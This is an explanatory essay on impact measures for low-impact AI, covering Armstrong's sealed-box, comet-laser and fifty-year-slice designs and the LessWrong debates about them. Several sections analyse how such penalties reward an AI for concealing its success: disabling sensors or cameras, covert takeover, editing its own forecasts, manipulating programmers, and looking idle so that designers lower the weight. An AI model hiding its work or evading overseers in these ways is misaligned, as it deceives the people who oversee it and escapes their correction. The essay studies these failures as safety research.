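# What others learn from an AI's existence, and how impact measures count it

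## How an impact penalty comes to count what people learn

A low-impact agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) designed to reach a goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Its designers need an impact measure, a rule that assigns a number to how much the AI changes the world, to set the penalty they subtract from its score. The best-known early proposals calculated this number by comparing the world containing the AI with the world as it would have been without it.

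An impact penalty that compares the world with the AI to the world without it can also count how people react to learning that such a machine works. Investors may pay for more of them, governments may write rules for them, and rival laboratories may copy the design. Without the AI, none of this would happen, or it would happen later and differently, so all of it can add to the penalty. These reactions come from existence information, which is what others learn from the fact that an AI exists, is running or has succeeded, apart from the content of any message it sends. An AI penalized for existence information can protect its score by doing nothing or by making sure that nobody finds out about it.

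### A simple goal without a limit

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with simple goals such as "make paperclips". A weak AI with that goal improves a production line. A very powerful one can make more paperclips by taking over the Earth's resources and then sending expeditions to use those of the other planets. The goal includes no penalty for doing this and, taken literally, requires it.

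Even an AI with a fixed quota can have reason to keep working. If it has been told to make a thousand paperclips and is 99.9 per cent certain that it has, it can still raise its expected score by counting them again with better instruments. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, cites the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full.

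Designers could instead write prohibitions into the goal, beginning with "and don't kill anyone". Armstrong and Levinstein object that the list must lengthen as the AI's power grows, because a more powerful AI can do harm in more ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty in much simpler machines. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, and there are too many kinds of vase to forbid knocking over each one individually. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. But side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing), which is a reason to penalise them in general.

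Low impact is appealing because it may be easier to specify. Arbital suggests that "have few side effects" may turn out to have a simple core, whereas "have no bad side effects" requires a full account of what people value. But a measure that does not distinguish good changes from bad ones also cannot distinguish welcome news from unwelcome news.

Nobody proposes such agents as the final form of AI. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists uses that include a careful testing environment for AIs of uncertain ability and early AIs with limited tasks. In both cases, outsiders would be unusually keen to learn the results.

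### Goal, penalty and weight

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI an objective with two parts:

U = u − μR

The term u represents the goal and might, for example, rise with the number of paperclips. R is the penalty, which grows with the AI's impact, and the weight μ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the goal. The AI chooses the plan with the highest expected U.

The designers must put a ceiling on u. Without one, an AI that gains a point for every paperclip can always offset a larger impact penalty by making more paperclips. For example, it would accept a penalty of one million for a plan that yields two million clips. If u runs only from 0 to 1, an AI that can always do nothing and score 0 will never accept a penalty larger than 1, because 1 is the most it can gain from the goal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in an early online discussion of the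 idea. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score near the ceiling should be fairly easy to reach, so that the AI has very little to gain from a drastic plan.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through a small case in a February 2013 post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. In his example, u is 1 if the AI makes at least one paperclip and 0 if it makes none. If the AI does nothing, u and the penalty R are both 0. If it makes a paperclip or two and not much else, u is close to 1 and R is close to 0. If it optimises the whole universe, u is very slightly closer to 1 and R is, with luck, very high. The modest plan wins provided that making a paperclip really does leave R close to 0, but what others learn from the AI's existence puts that in doubt.

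### The world in which the signal fails

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, divide the problem of low impact into three: choosing a world to compare with, choosing a measure of the difference, and predicting the effects of an action well enough to apply the measure. The world to compare with is the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI never comes on. (An agent that compared everything with the moment of its start would, as Amodei and colleagues noted, resist every later change, including changes that other people make.)

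Chance decides whether the AI comes on, which gives "the AI never comes on" a definite meaning. The start signal travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny probability of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through and switches the AI on, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The AI only has to predict what follows from two outcomes of a physical process, so it doesn't have to imagine its own nonexistence, which Armstrong in 2013 called "asking for trouble". The designers can make ¬X as improbable as they like, because a probability conditional on an event does not depend on how probable the event is. The gas works roughly like the coin toss that assigns patients to groups in a medical trial. If chance alone separates X from ¬X, any later difference between the two sets of worlds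 comes from the AI having started.

Researchers still use comparisons of this kind. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a "baseline value" as the value people would get, from the moment an agent becomes available, if nobody deployed it, and calls any performance below that detrimental. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends a related family of penalties for changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals.

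### Measuring the difference

A world with a running AI always differs from one without it. Any fully detailed world has probability zero under either X or ¬X, depending on whether it contains the active AI, so a direct comparison finds total difference however well the AI behaves. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them.

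Write V_w for the full list of values that the variables take in a world w. One version of the penalty is then

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

For each possible combination of readings, the AI estimates how probable that combination is if the AI comes on and how probable it is if the AI stays off. R is the largest difference between the two probabilities, ignoring sign, across all combinations. Nobody has to measure the billion variables.

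Two features of the formula affect how it counts existence information. This R cannot exceed 1, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein write that R has no upper bound. If u also ranges from 0 to 1, the penalty can outweigh the entire goal only when μ exceeds 1. In addition, with billions of variables, nearly every combination is very improbable under either condition, so a change spread thinly over many combinations may leave the largest gap small. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and an earlier proposal by Armstrong added up the gaps over all the groups of worlds. Such a sum registers diffuse social change much more reliably than a maximum does.

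### Four facts an observer may learn

Suppose a laboratory builds a paperclip-making AI, sends the start signal, and the signal gets through. An outsider may now learn that the laboratory built the AI, that the AI is on, that it did something, and that it did it well. Each fact has its own evidence. A press release before the launch reveals only that the laboratory built the AI. The hum of a cooling system would show that the AI is on. A new paperclip shows that it acted, but an outsider has to inspect the paperclip to know that it acted well.

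If the gas blocks the signal, the laboratory still owns the same machine and has still put out the same press release. People react to the AI's construction in this world too, so their reaction cancels out when the AI subtracts one probability from the other. The penalty therefore leaves out that reaction, however important it may be. The comparison in Marklund and colleagues also leaves it out, because it begins once the agent is available and covers only what follows if nobody deploys it.

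Under ¬X the AI is not on, so people cannot learn that it is on, that it has done something or that it has done it well. Anything they do because they learned one of these things therefore appears on only one side of the subtraction. When Armstrong and Levinstein write of effects that come from the AI's "mere existence", they mean effects of its being active, since a dormant AI also exists under ¬X.

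People can learn each of the three facts in a different way. In a November 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagined an AI being switched on publicly, with the press recording and people tweeting about it. Everyone would then know whether X or ¬X had occurred, so the AI would have changed the world even if it did nothing afterward. He put the AI in a room for privacy. Armstrong and Levinstein's box is likewise meant to stop people from seeing that the AI is active, while the penalty is meant to restrain the AI.

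Walls can hide that the AI is on, but not a result that has to leave the room to be useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the AI sends out a coherent message, the message's existence shows that the AI came on and did something, because under ¬X there would ordinarily have been nothing to write it. In 2013, Armstrong separated the AI's message from the indirect effect of confirming that the AI exists and performs, though the message usually provides that confirmation too. He wrote that an AI could have a massive effect just by existing and answering one question correctly, because people would hurry to build more AIs and write philosophical papers about them.

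### From the switch to the stock exchange

X leads to the penalty in few steps. The signal gets through and the AI makes its paperclips. Someone sees them and comes to believe that the AI works. That belief leads a person to make a decision, such as buying shares or funding a programme, that changes a variable on the list.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the list holds a single variable, whether a certain government funds a new AI programme next year. The probability of funding is 0.5 if officials believe that the AI works and 0.1 if they don't. They come to believe it with probability 0.9 under X and never under ¬X. The probability of funding is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46 given X and 0.1 given ¬X, so R is 0.46 − 0.1 = 0.36.

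R would also be 0.36 if the AI had forged a minister's signature, with the same effect on the odds of funding. The formula includes the probabilities of the final readings but not how the change came about, so an honest report about some paperclips and a forged order with the same effect have the same R.

As long as the AI affects the variable only through what officials believe, the same figure comes out as a product:

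R = (0.9 − 0) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.36

The left-hand bracket is how much switching on the AI changes what people believe, and the right-hand bracket is how much that belief changes what they do. An AI can lower R by shrinking either bracket. It can keep people from learning that it works, or it can interfere with how they respond once they have learned it.

Leaving beliefs about the AI off the list of variables would not keep existence information out of R, because those beliefs affect other variables. Armstrong and Levinstein leave out variables too closely tied to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but allow the consumption of the entire county if the AI's share is likely to be lost in the noise. The effects of beliefs are harder to isolate. News of a working AI has no effect on the rotation of Io, but it may well move share prices in Shanghai. The designers would have to exclude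 every variable that human decisions about AI can affect, and those are among the variables most likely to reveal an AI that is gathering power.

An impact penalty can count people's reactions to news of a successful AI because their general direction is easy to forecast, even when the details are not. For example, more investors will probably call the laboratory, though no one can say which ones. Many other effects are too unpredictable to count. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice narrowly wins. The consequence is large, but it should not count as high impact because nobody could have predicted it. Their penalty, R, does not count it, because R compares forecasts, and the AI's forecast of the election is the same whether or not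 it serves apricots. A better model of human behaviour will often sharpen the forecast of people's reactions, and with it the penalty.

The penalty also restrains the AI less when people can see that it is on. Christiano's limit on the acceptable penalty assumed that doing nothing scores 0. If switching the AI on already produces a penalty, doing nothing has a negative score, and the AI will accept that unavoidable penalty plus a further penalty up to the value of achieving the goal. The problem is worse under the maximum formula. Suppose public excitement has opened a gap of 0.36 that the AI cannot close. Every other combination of readings can then shift by up to 0.36 without increasing R. Arbital similarly warns that a large consequence the designers intended should not be allowed to "max out and blur" the measure.

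### The assumption of 2012

Armstrong saw the difficulty at the outset, in his 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which asked readers to help make the idea rigorous. In his example, one AI writes the source code of another, and a chance event X decides whether the code goes through or is erased. The goal is to make paperclips, with no credit beyond a thousand. The second AI wanders round an open factory without any extra precautions, so anyone could watch it. Armstrong assumed that he could ignore "the long-term social impact of successfully deploying reduced impact AIs". He called this a "somewhat tricky point" and said it was not clear how to achieve it, though he mentioned making the AI indifferent to the effect, or committing to a million different experiments so that no single one mattered much. He expected the problem to be acute only for the initial runs.

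The assumption was reasonable for a first sketch, since Armstrong had not yet settled how to measure the difference between two worlds. But it removed from the model the one effect that even a perfectly behaved paperclip-maker would have. By 2015, he and Levinstein no longer set that effect aside. They wrote that the mere fact of the AI having done anything might get reported and commented upon, and might affect the whole future development of AI, economic policy and philosophy. They concluded that for some tasks there may be no safe value of μ.

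A remedy for this must neither penalise the AI into idleness nor reward it for deceiving people. On the first requirement, Arbital says a penalty should be set at a level where the AI does something besides minimising the penalty. For existence information, this means the reward for useful work must exceed the penalty, even when the people who asked for the work can see it. On the second, Arbital observes that if an AI's task is to paint cars pink, its owners do not want it to obscure people's vision so that they fail to notice the colour. They would want even less for it to edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, which would reduce the right-hand bracket of the product to zero. A proposal can meet either requirement by failing the other, because an idle AI deceives nobody and an AI that conceals its work may still get a lot done.

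## A paperclip made in a sealed box: why the penalty can reward hiding it

The simplest way to stop people from reacting to a paperclip is to destroy it before anyone sees it. Armstrong built his February 2013 design around this idea. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, he called the example non-realistic and said that for the moment he cared about whether it worked in principle: whether a penalty on predictable change could make a powerful AI build one paperclip and stop, even with the tools to do far more. The most damaging objection concerned the experimenters' knowledge of the result, which blowing up the paperclip cannot destroy.

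### One hour in the box

The box contains two AIs. The "master" is on, but has no manipulators and can only write source code for the "disciple", which is off. Thirty minutes after the start, a random process produces a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. If it produces a 1 (event X), the code goes into the disciple, which starts to work. If it produces a 0 (event ¬X), the disciple stays off. Thirty minutes later, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclip.

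Armstrong assumed that the disciple could easily get out of the box, and he gave it machinery that it could use to make paperclips or to take over the universe. Only the master's objective keeps it inside, because the master decides what kind of disciple to write. A chaotic cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box to scramble any small difference that the work inside makes to the world outside.

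The penalty compares only the later future. Armstrong marked off a region of space and time, F, which might contain everything from two hours after the start onwards, and so begins an hour after the blast. Write w_F for one possible course of events in that region. The master estimates how probable each w_F is under X and under ¬X, and adds up the gaps:

R = Σ |P(w_F|X) − P(w_F|¬X)|

Armstrong wrote this as an integral and let different futures have different weights. He also included μ in R, so when he and his readers speak of a penalty of 1, they mean μR = 1.

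Whatever happens in the box during the hour lies outside F, so the master isn't penalized for it. Afterwards, a world in which the disciple made a paperclip differs from one in which it never ran only in the motions of the gas. Armstrong assumed that the master cannot "unravel chaos", meaning that it cannot work out what those motions will lead to. The master's forecasts for the two cases are then identical, the penalty R is exactly 0, and a disciple that makes one paperclip gets nearly the full value of u.

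If the master is somewhat cleverer than its designers thought, it may predict a small difference after all. R then rises above 0 for the modest plan, which makes doing nothing more attractive. Armstrong considered this a great security feature, since an AI that exceeded expectations would fail by staying idle. He also saw that the designers would have to set the penalty low enough for the AI to do something, and that an AI might deliberately stay idle to persuade them to set it too low.

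### What the explosion leaves behind

Armstrong published the post on LessWrong, an online forum, where a reader called CCC replied that the experimenters would still learn something useful after the blast, namely whether the disciple had built the paperclip. Learning that it had may encourage them to continue with AI research. Their later work falls inside F and so counts towards R, which gives the disciple a reason to hide from them that it built the paperclip. CCC suggested that it could demolish or subvert the sensors in the antimatter cloud, or do nothing until a few seconds before the explosion and then rush to make a single paperclip, so that few observations of it escape. CCC considered this a fairly innocuous AI failure.

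Armstrong narrowed the case in response. He said he was assuming that nobody observes the AI and that the experimenters are very unlikely to detect the paperclip, and he added a note saying so to the post. CCC accepted this as a temporary solution but pointed out that it left open how to get anything useful from the system. Another reader had the same complaint about the gas, since a barrier that erases every small change also prevents the owner from collecting the paperclip. Armstrong agreed that getting useful work from the system was the next challenge.

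Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, turned CCC's point into a dilemma. Nobody would build the AI if its paperclip made no difference to them, so the builders must expect a useful paperclip to influence the future. If people notice it and act on it, the penalty may be far above 1, while u can contribute at most 1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI would then refuse to work. But it might do better by making the paperclip and then very carefully taking over the universe, so that nobody ever learns about the paperclip or the takeover and nobody acts differently. If the AI can do this with a penalty below 1, its total score is positive, which is better than the 0 it gets for refusing.

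Nesov argued that changing the strength of the penalty would not separate the danger of a cover-up from the danger that the AI produces no paperclip. A stronger penalty is more likely to rule out the cover-up, but it is also more likely to rule out producing the paperclip. A weaker one may allow both.

A reader of *The mathematics of reduced impact* had already warned in 2012 that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would exert a lot of power. Christiano's limit of 1 on the penalty that an AI will accept helps only if drastic action reliably incurs a penalty of at least 1. Nesov described drastic action taken to keep the penalty below that limit. Arbital gives a related example, under the heading "stasis incentives", in which an AI that has cured cancer spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

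### Is a secret takeover cheaper than an open one?

Armstrong was pleased with the objection (he had hoped someone would turn CCC's small point into "a world-altering consequence"), but he thought it failed. R uses the AI's own forecasts, so it doesn't matter whether people can detect a takeover. An AI that plans a secret takeover knows it will happen. He asked Nesov to consider three worlds. In w1 the AI does nothing, in w2 it takes over discreetly, and in w3 it takes over blatantly. A human observer would probably group w1 with w2, but the AI never would, and from its perspective w1 is no closer to w2 than to w3.

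Armstrong then assigned probabilities to the worlds. Suppose the disciple succeeds at whatever the master programs it to do. Under ¬X, w1 is certain. If the master has written code for a discreet takeover, w2 is certain under X, so the gaps are 1 for w1 and 1 for w2, which add up to 2. If the code is for a blatant takeover, w3 is certain under X instead, and the gaps for w1 and w3 also add up to 2. Hiding the takeover therefore doesn't lower the AI's penalty.

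Nesov objected to treating w2, "the AI takes over discreetly", as a single item in the sum, because it covers an enormous number of detailed futures and the AI cannot predict which of them will occur. R adds up the gaps between the two forecasts across those futures, so it depends on how much the forecasts overlap. Nesov expected a discreet takeover to resemble inaction more than a blatant one does, and therefore to have a smaller R. He added that the designers need R to follow this intuitive similarity anyway, because they want it to be small when the AI makes a useless paperclip. Armstrong replied that his probabilities of 1 were a simplification, and that he needed only the two takeovers to be about equally likely to succeed.

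The answer depends on how finely the AI describes the future. If the description includes the disciple's hidden machinery, every future with a takeover differs from every future without one. The forecasts for inaction and for takeover then do not overlap, so both kinds of takeover have the largest possible sum, 2, however many detailed futures the AI spreads its probability across. Armstrong is right in this case, which is the one in his post, because the AI there groups futures together only when it cannot tell them apart. If the designers instead supply a list of variables, as Armstrong and Levinstein later did, and the hidden machinery affects none of them, a perfectly discreet takeover has an R of 0 and Nesov is right.

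But a fine description also penalizes the modest plan as heavily as conquering the universe once the paperclip leaves the box. If the paperclip lies in a drawer for years, and the AI knows it is there, it exists in every future under X and in none under ¬X, so the forecasts again have no overlap and the sum is again 2. Armstrong's formula avoided this result because the explosion removed the paperclip before the comparison began. For a paperclip that anyone can use, the designers have to describe the world coarsely enough to leave the paperclip out, and such a description may also leave out a well-hidden takeover.

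Elithrion, another participant in the discussion of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, thought Nesov's argument had a bigger problem than the one raised in the dispute over secret and open takeovers. Even if a secret takeover has a lower R than an open one, it may still have a far higher R than making a paperclip. An AI that could make a paperclip with a very low R would have no reason to take over anything. Elithrion allowed that, with weaker assumptions, someone might argue that making a paperclip is in some way equivalent to an open takeover, but expected this to be hard to argue.

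This is correct for the sealed box, where nobody sees the paperclip and R is already close to 0. It does not settle the question for useful work, where the AI compares the cover-up with a paperclip that people notice. Nesov's argument holds there only if people's reactions are predictable enough to give the noticed paperclip a large penalty, and if the AI can suppress those reactions in a way that gets a smaller one. Taking over the universe is unlikely to meet the second condition. Disabling a sensor, which was CCC's example, is much more likely to meet it, although CCC considered it harmless.

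Elithrion and Armstrong also rely on the AI being unable to hide things from itself. Another comment pointed out that if the AI's forecasting module is not part of its objective, the AI could alter the module to assign probability 0 to everything. All the gaps would then be 0, and the AI could optimise the universe without penalty. Armstrong had assumed that the AI cannot directly change its own components. He gave the master no manipulators because with them it could "freely hack itself", but an AI that does useful work in the world will usually have some.

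### Concealment in a four-outcome example

An example with invented numbers shows how concealment can be penalised less than honest work. Suppose the list has two variables: whether funding for AI surges next year, and whether somebody suffers serious harm. The probability of a surge is 0.2 if nobody learns that the AI succeeded and 0.6 if people do. Hiding the success keeps that probability at 0.2, but the act of hiding it (cutting the power to a building full of cameras, for example) carries a 0.1 probability of serious harm, whether or not funding surges. Without concealment, the probability of harm is 0.

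The AI can stay idle and unobserved, succeed openly, or succeed in secret. If it stays idle, every probability is the same as under ¬X, so the first column below is also the baseline.

| Outcome | Idle | Open success | Concealed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, no harm | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| No surge, no harm | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Surge and harm | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| No surge, but harm | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
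| Largest gap from the baseline (R) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Under the maximum formula, R is the largest gap between a plan's column and the first column. Open success moves 0.4 of the probability from "no surge" to "surge", so its R is 0.4. The largest gap for concealed success is 0.08.

Let u be 1 for success, whether or not anyone knows about it, and 0 for idleness. The three scores are then:

- Idle: U = 0
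- Open success: U = 1 − 0.4μ
- Concealed success: U = 1 − 0.08μ

Concealed success scores higher than open success at every positive weight μ, so no positive weight leads the AI to do the work openly. Concealed success also scores higher than doing nothing as long as 0.08μ is less than 1, or μ is below 12.5. Above 12.5, the AI does nothing.

Most people who commissioned the work would prefer the open version, because it causes no harm and the extra funding may be welcome or at worst a nuisance. Under R, however, a 40-point change in the odds of a budget decision counts for more than a 10 per cent risk of somebody being badly hurt. Adding up the gaps instead of taking the largest gives 0.8 for open success and 0.2 for concealed success. Open success still gets the larger penalty, though the AI now does nothing when μ is above 5.

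The result depends on how likely concealment is to cause harm. Let h be that chance. The largest gap for concealed success is 0.8h, which stays below 0.4 until h reaches one half, so the AI would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of serious harm to hide its success. If concealment made harm certain, as a takeover might, its R would be 0.8 and the AI would rather work in the open. With these numbers, Elithrion is right about a takeover, but Nesov's dilemma remains for anything that does less than about half as much damage.

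A cleverer AI may also be less safe here, contrary to what Armstrong expected. Better forecasts raise R for open success, which by itself would make the AI more likely to do nothing. But greater skill also lets the AI hide its success with less disturbance, which lowers R for concealment and can make the AI more willing to work in secret.

### Lowering the weight until something happens

Designers who do not know the right μ might try to find it by experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then gradually reducing it until the AI takes an action that increases u. They think this is unsafe because nobody knows how large each reduction should be. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions, and the next one might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous.

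Even with these invented numbers, the ranges are hard to guess. Suppose the designers add a third variable that has nothing to do with the AI, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Each of the four outcomes splits into two, each half as likely, so every gap halves. R falls to 0.2 for open success and 0.04 for concealed success, and the weight above which the AI stays idle doubles from 12.5 to 25, although the AI's behaviour affects the world just as it did before. With millions of variables, the designers would have little idea which weight to try first.

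A smaller step size would not fix what Armstrong and Levinstein call the central failure. If news of even a harmless action has the wide effects they fear, there may be no safe range for μ, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

Lowering the penalty's weight, μ, does not solve the problem, as the case of open success in the illustration shows. If the AI is too weak to conceal anything, it will work openly when μ is below 2.5, since 1 − 0.4μ is then positive. But at such a weight it would also accept a 40 per cent chance of a disaster if it could not succeed without one. Whether that range is safe therefore depends on which plans are available to the AI, and the penalty was meant to work without the designers knowing that. Armstrong and Levinstein present their conclusion as a possibility and do not prove it. It holds for tasks where the news is both unavoidable and predictably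 important, and many small tasks may not be like that.

Designers who lower μ until the AI acts can be misled if the AI can conceal its work. A plan beats idleness when u − μR > 0, or μ < u/R, so as μ falls, the first plan to replace idleness is the one with the highest u/R. This ratio is 2.5 for open success and 12.5 for concealed success. Designers who start at μ = 20 will see an idle AI. Just below 12.5, the AI begins to succeed in secret, but nine times out of ten it will still look idle. The designers will probably think the weight is still too high and lower it again. In 2013 Armstrong worried about an AI that stays inactive on purpose to get a lower penalty. This AI gets the same result by hiding its success, without aiming for a lower penalty.

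### Leaving people's reactions out of the penalty

The AI in the illustration hides its success because R includes what other people decide to do. The researcher Alex Turner later called this kind of problem "clinginess". In *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, he describes an AI that is responsible for every side effect, including those of other agents' actions. The AI therefore has a reason to guard against side effects everywhere in the universe it can reach.

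One of Turner's remedies changes the world used for comparison. It applies to a simplified setting in which earlier actions do not change what anyone can do later. In the new comparison world, the AI does nothing, but people behave as if they had watched it carry out its plan. Their reaction then appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out. In the funding example, the probability of a surge after an open success would be 0.6 on both sides, so R for open success would be 0. Concealed success would still have an R of 0.08 because of the possible harm. The AI would therefore prefer to work openly at every positive μ.

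Turner saw that if the penalty excludes the effects of people's choices, the AI can avoid it by getting people to do its "dirty work". An AI that wanted more funding could campaign for it as hard as it liked without being penalised for the result. Turner asked how a measure that makes no value judgements could distinguish an AI that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something ordinary, after which someone decides to break a vase. He knew of no method, and he suspected that the trade-off was fundamental: counting people's reactions encourages the AI to control them, but leaving them out lets the AI use people as tools.

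A commenter doubted the first half of this trade-off, arguing that holding people in stasis is itself a very large effect, so a penalty that includes their reactions might only encourage the AI to avoid undue influence over them. This argument resembles Elithrion's defence of the sealed box. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without also giving the AI a strong incentive to offset. The commenter's point is persuasive about putting the whole population in stasis, which would disturb almost any list of variables, but much less so about disabling one camera, which would disturb very few variables and might be all the AI needs.

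## A comet and a laser: leaving no trace except through one channel

Nine months after the antimatter box, Armstrong tried to get useful output from a low-impact agent. In *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading towards Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim the laser, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has the crude goal "save all humans", can move about and is not seriously contained. Armstrong wanted an objective that would make this AI hand over the coordinates, do nothing else and switch itself off for good.

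Everyone who survives the comet will know that an AI worked, so existence information is very hard to avoid here. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had assumed away people's reactions to such information. This time he began with a penalty so strict that the AI must leave no trace of having run, and then exempted one wire from it.

### Looking back from fifty years on

Armstrong starts from an imaginary Mr. Y. Suppose investigators search the whole world and the surrounding solar system in fifty years' time, feed everything to the best computers there are, and find no evidence for or against Mr. Y ever having existed. He then probably had very little impact. (The reverse does not follow, since plenty of people leave records without changing much.)

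An AI might deceive human investigators or leave none alive, so Armstrong made the search hypothetical. Before it acts, the AI estimates what a much stronger reasoner would find. The AI assigns probabilities using P′, which has limited time and memory. The stronger reasoner uses P, an idealised version with almost unlimited amounts of both. The AI cannot work out exactly what P would give, but it can make sensible guesses, much as a student can tell that a professor would find the mistake in a proof.

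P examines s, a slice of the future about a metre thick that contains every point fifty years ahead. Anything that gets from today to a date sixty years away must cross the slice, so any lasting effect of the AI has to pass through it. S is all the information in the slice, namely the position and velocity of every particle, with a little noise. Armstrong assumes deterministic physics, so without the noise P could reconstruct the past perfectly from the data.

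He measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio:

P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)

X and ¬X are still the success and failure of the start signal, and B is the background knowledge about the world before the AI came on. The numerator is the probability of finding exactly the data S if the AI came on, and the denominator is the probability of the same data if it stayed off. A large ratio is strong evidence that the AI ran. A ratio close to 1 means the slice contains hardly any evidence either way.

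The AI can't know S beforehand, partly because S depends on what it does, so its penalty R is the expected value of the ratio. If its forecasts are accurate, it can't push R below 1 by planting evidence that it never ran. In the earlier funding example, the probability that the programme is funded was 0.46 if the AI comes on and 0.1 if it stays off. An examiner who finds the programme funded gets a ratio of 0.46/0.1 = 4.6, and one who finds it unfunded gets 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. The expected ratio is 0.46 × 4.6 + 0.54 × 0.6 = 2.44. This kind of average is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The AI therefore minimises its penalty by making the future look as it would have without it.

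Armstrong's dispute with Nesov over discreet takeovers depended on how finely the AI describes the future. The slice includes every particle, so unnoticed machinery counts as much as machinery everyone has noticed. A small deed can still escape the penalty, because its traces may be too faint for even P to detect after fifty years of ordinary disorder.

### A room without a lock

The AI works in a room with enough tools to do whatever it wants, including leave. After an hour, the designers thoroughly overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. Armstrong put the AI there to give it "the option of pretending it never existed".

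After a public launch, the AI could reduce its penalty only by tampering with the recordings or influencing the people who had watched. It would have much less to cover up if it were launched in a private room and stayed quiet.

### Forty-nine years at large

A reader of *Reduced impact AI* noticed that P covers only the fiftieth year, so a sufficiently advanced AI could cause havoc for forty-nine years and spend the last one undoing it.

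Armstrong replied that the AI would have to do this well enough to deceive an intelligence greater than its own. It would have to return all the matter it had moved, reproduce the art and engineering of the missing decades, and create new people with false memories of a long history. A beam of light that left Earth a year and a half earlier would also carry a picture of what the AI was doing, so the AI would have to catch up with the beam and replace it with a false one. Mirrors around the solar system could stop the light from escaping, but the AI would then have to hide the mirrors and the material it had made them from. Armstrong suggested recording distant regions with less noise than the region near Earth, which would make escaped light even easier to detect.

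The reader also suggested adding a second slice at sixty years, to catch any subtle bias that the AI had slipped into the first, such as a change in the odds of future AI development. Armstrong liked this and proposed thickening the slice to cover the whole interval between the two dates. The reader agreed that a thick slice would also catch a burst of activity that began after the first date and died down before the second.

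The reader then suggested that an AI aiming the laser might break the comet into a dense cloud of dust, hiding Earth from the rest of the universe for forty-nine years. The AI would then have only Earth to restore. Armstrong said he would have to consider this more. The reader also wanted the slice to begin an hour after the AI starts, to leave the AI little time to misbehave. Armstrong had chosen fifty years so that every trace of the room's contents would fade, and he thought an earlier slice would need a more destructive end to the room. His replies are convincing against an AI that spends decades remaking the planet, but less so against brief, local misbehavior, which sends out little light and whose traces may fade over fifty years along with the harmless ones.

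Another reader worried that with too much noise the AI could take over the world unseen, and that with too little, P would detect the AI whatever it did, and minimising the ratio might have nothing to do with reducing impact. Armstrong thought the noise did not have to be set so precisely, because people would record a dangerous expansion and broadcast messages about it, whereas an hour's activity in a room is very hard to detect half a century later. If the designers put in too little noise, he expected the AI to do nothing except minimise its penalty. However, that would leave the AI inactive only if it had no evidence to clean up.

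*Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) offers a more concrete test, which Armstrong developed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two computers run in similarly shielded rooms. One calculates the digits of the number e until someone deletes the program, and the other runs an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Even the harmless program gives off some radiation, so it would be unreasonable to require that the AI leave no evidence at all. Instead, a hypothetical superintelligence samples data at random from the universe fifty years later. The AI passes if the superintelligence would need as much data to reach odds of 90 to 1 on whether the AI ran as it would need to reach the same odds on whether the e program ran.

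Armstrong immediately saw that an AI could cheat by expanding across the universe, finding out whether the e program had run, and publishing the answer everywhere. Evidence about the two machines would then be equally easy to find, and both would have an enormous impact. He suggested counting only evidence about the e program that is not also evidence about the AI, but wrote that the point needed more thought.

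Armstrong and Levinstein use sampling because an unbounded examiner with the whole slice might always detect an AI, however discreet. They let P see a random fraction ρ of the data and set R to the smallest fraction at which the expected ratio, in either direction, exceeds 10. As published, this R is larger the better the AI hides. Subtracting it in U = u − μR would reward the AI for being conspicuous, so designers would first have to reverse it, for instance by using 1 − ρ.

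### One correct answer

On its own, the undetectability test is, in Armstrong's words, "a complicated way of making the AI do absolutely nothing". Adding a goal u helps little, because for most values of μ the AI either ignores the penalty or stays idle. Armstrong did not know what would happen at the values in between.

Some work does pass the test. Armstrong imagines a constant stream of paperclips pouring into and out of the room. If the AI adds a few more, nobody is likely to notice, especially if the owners count them carelessly, and the addition will not be detectable in fifty years. An owner could use those paperclips, which the antimatter box did not allow. But the work is undetectable only because it makes so little difference to anyone.

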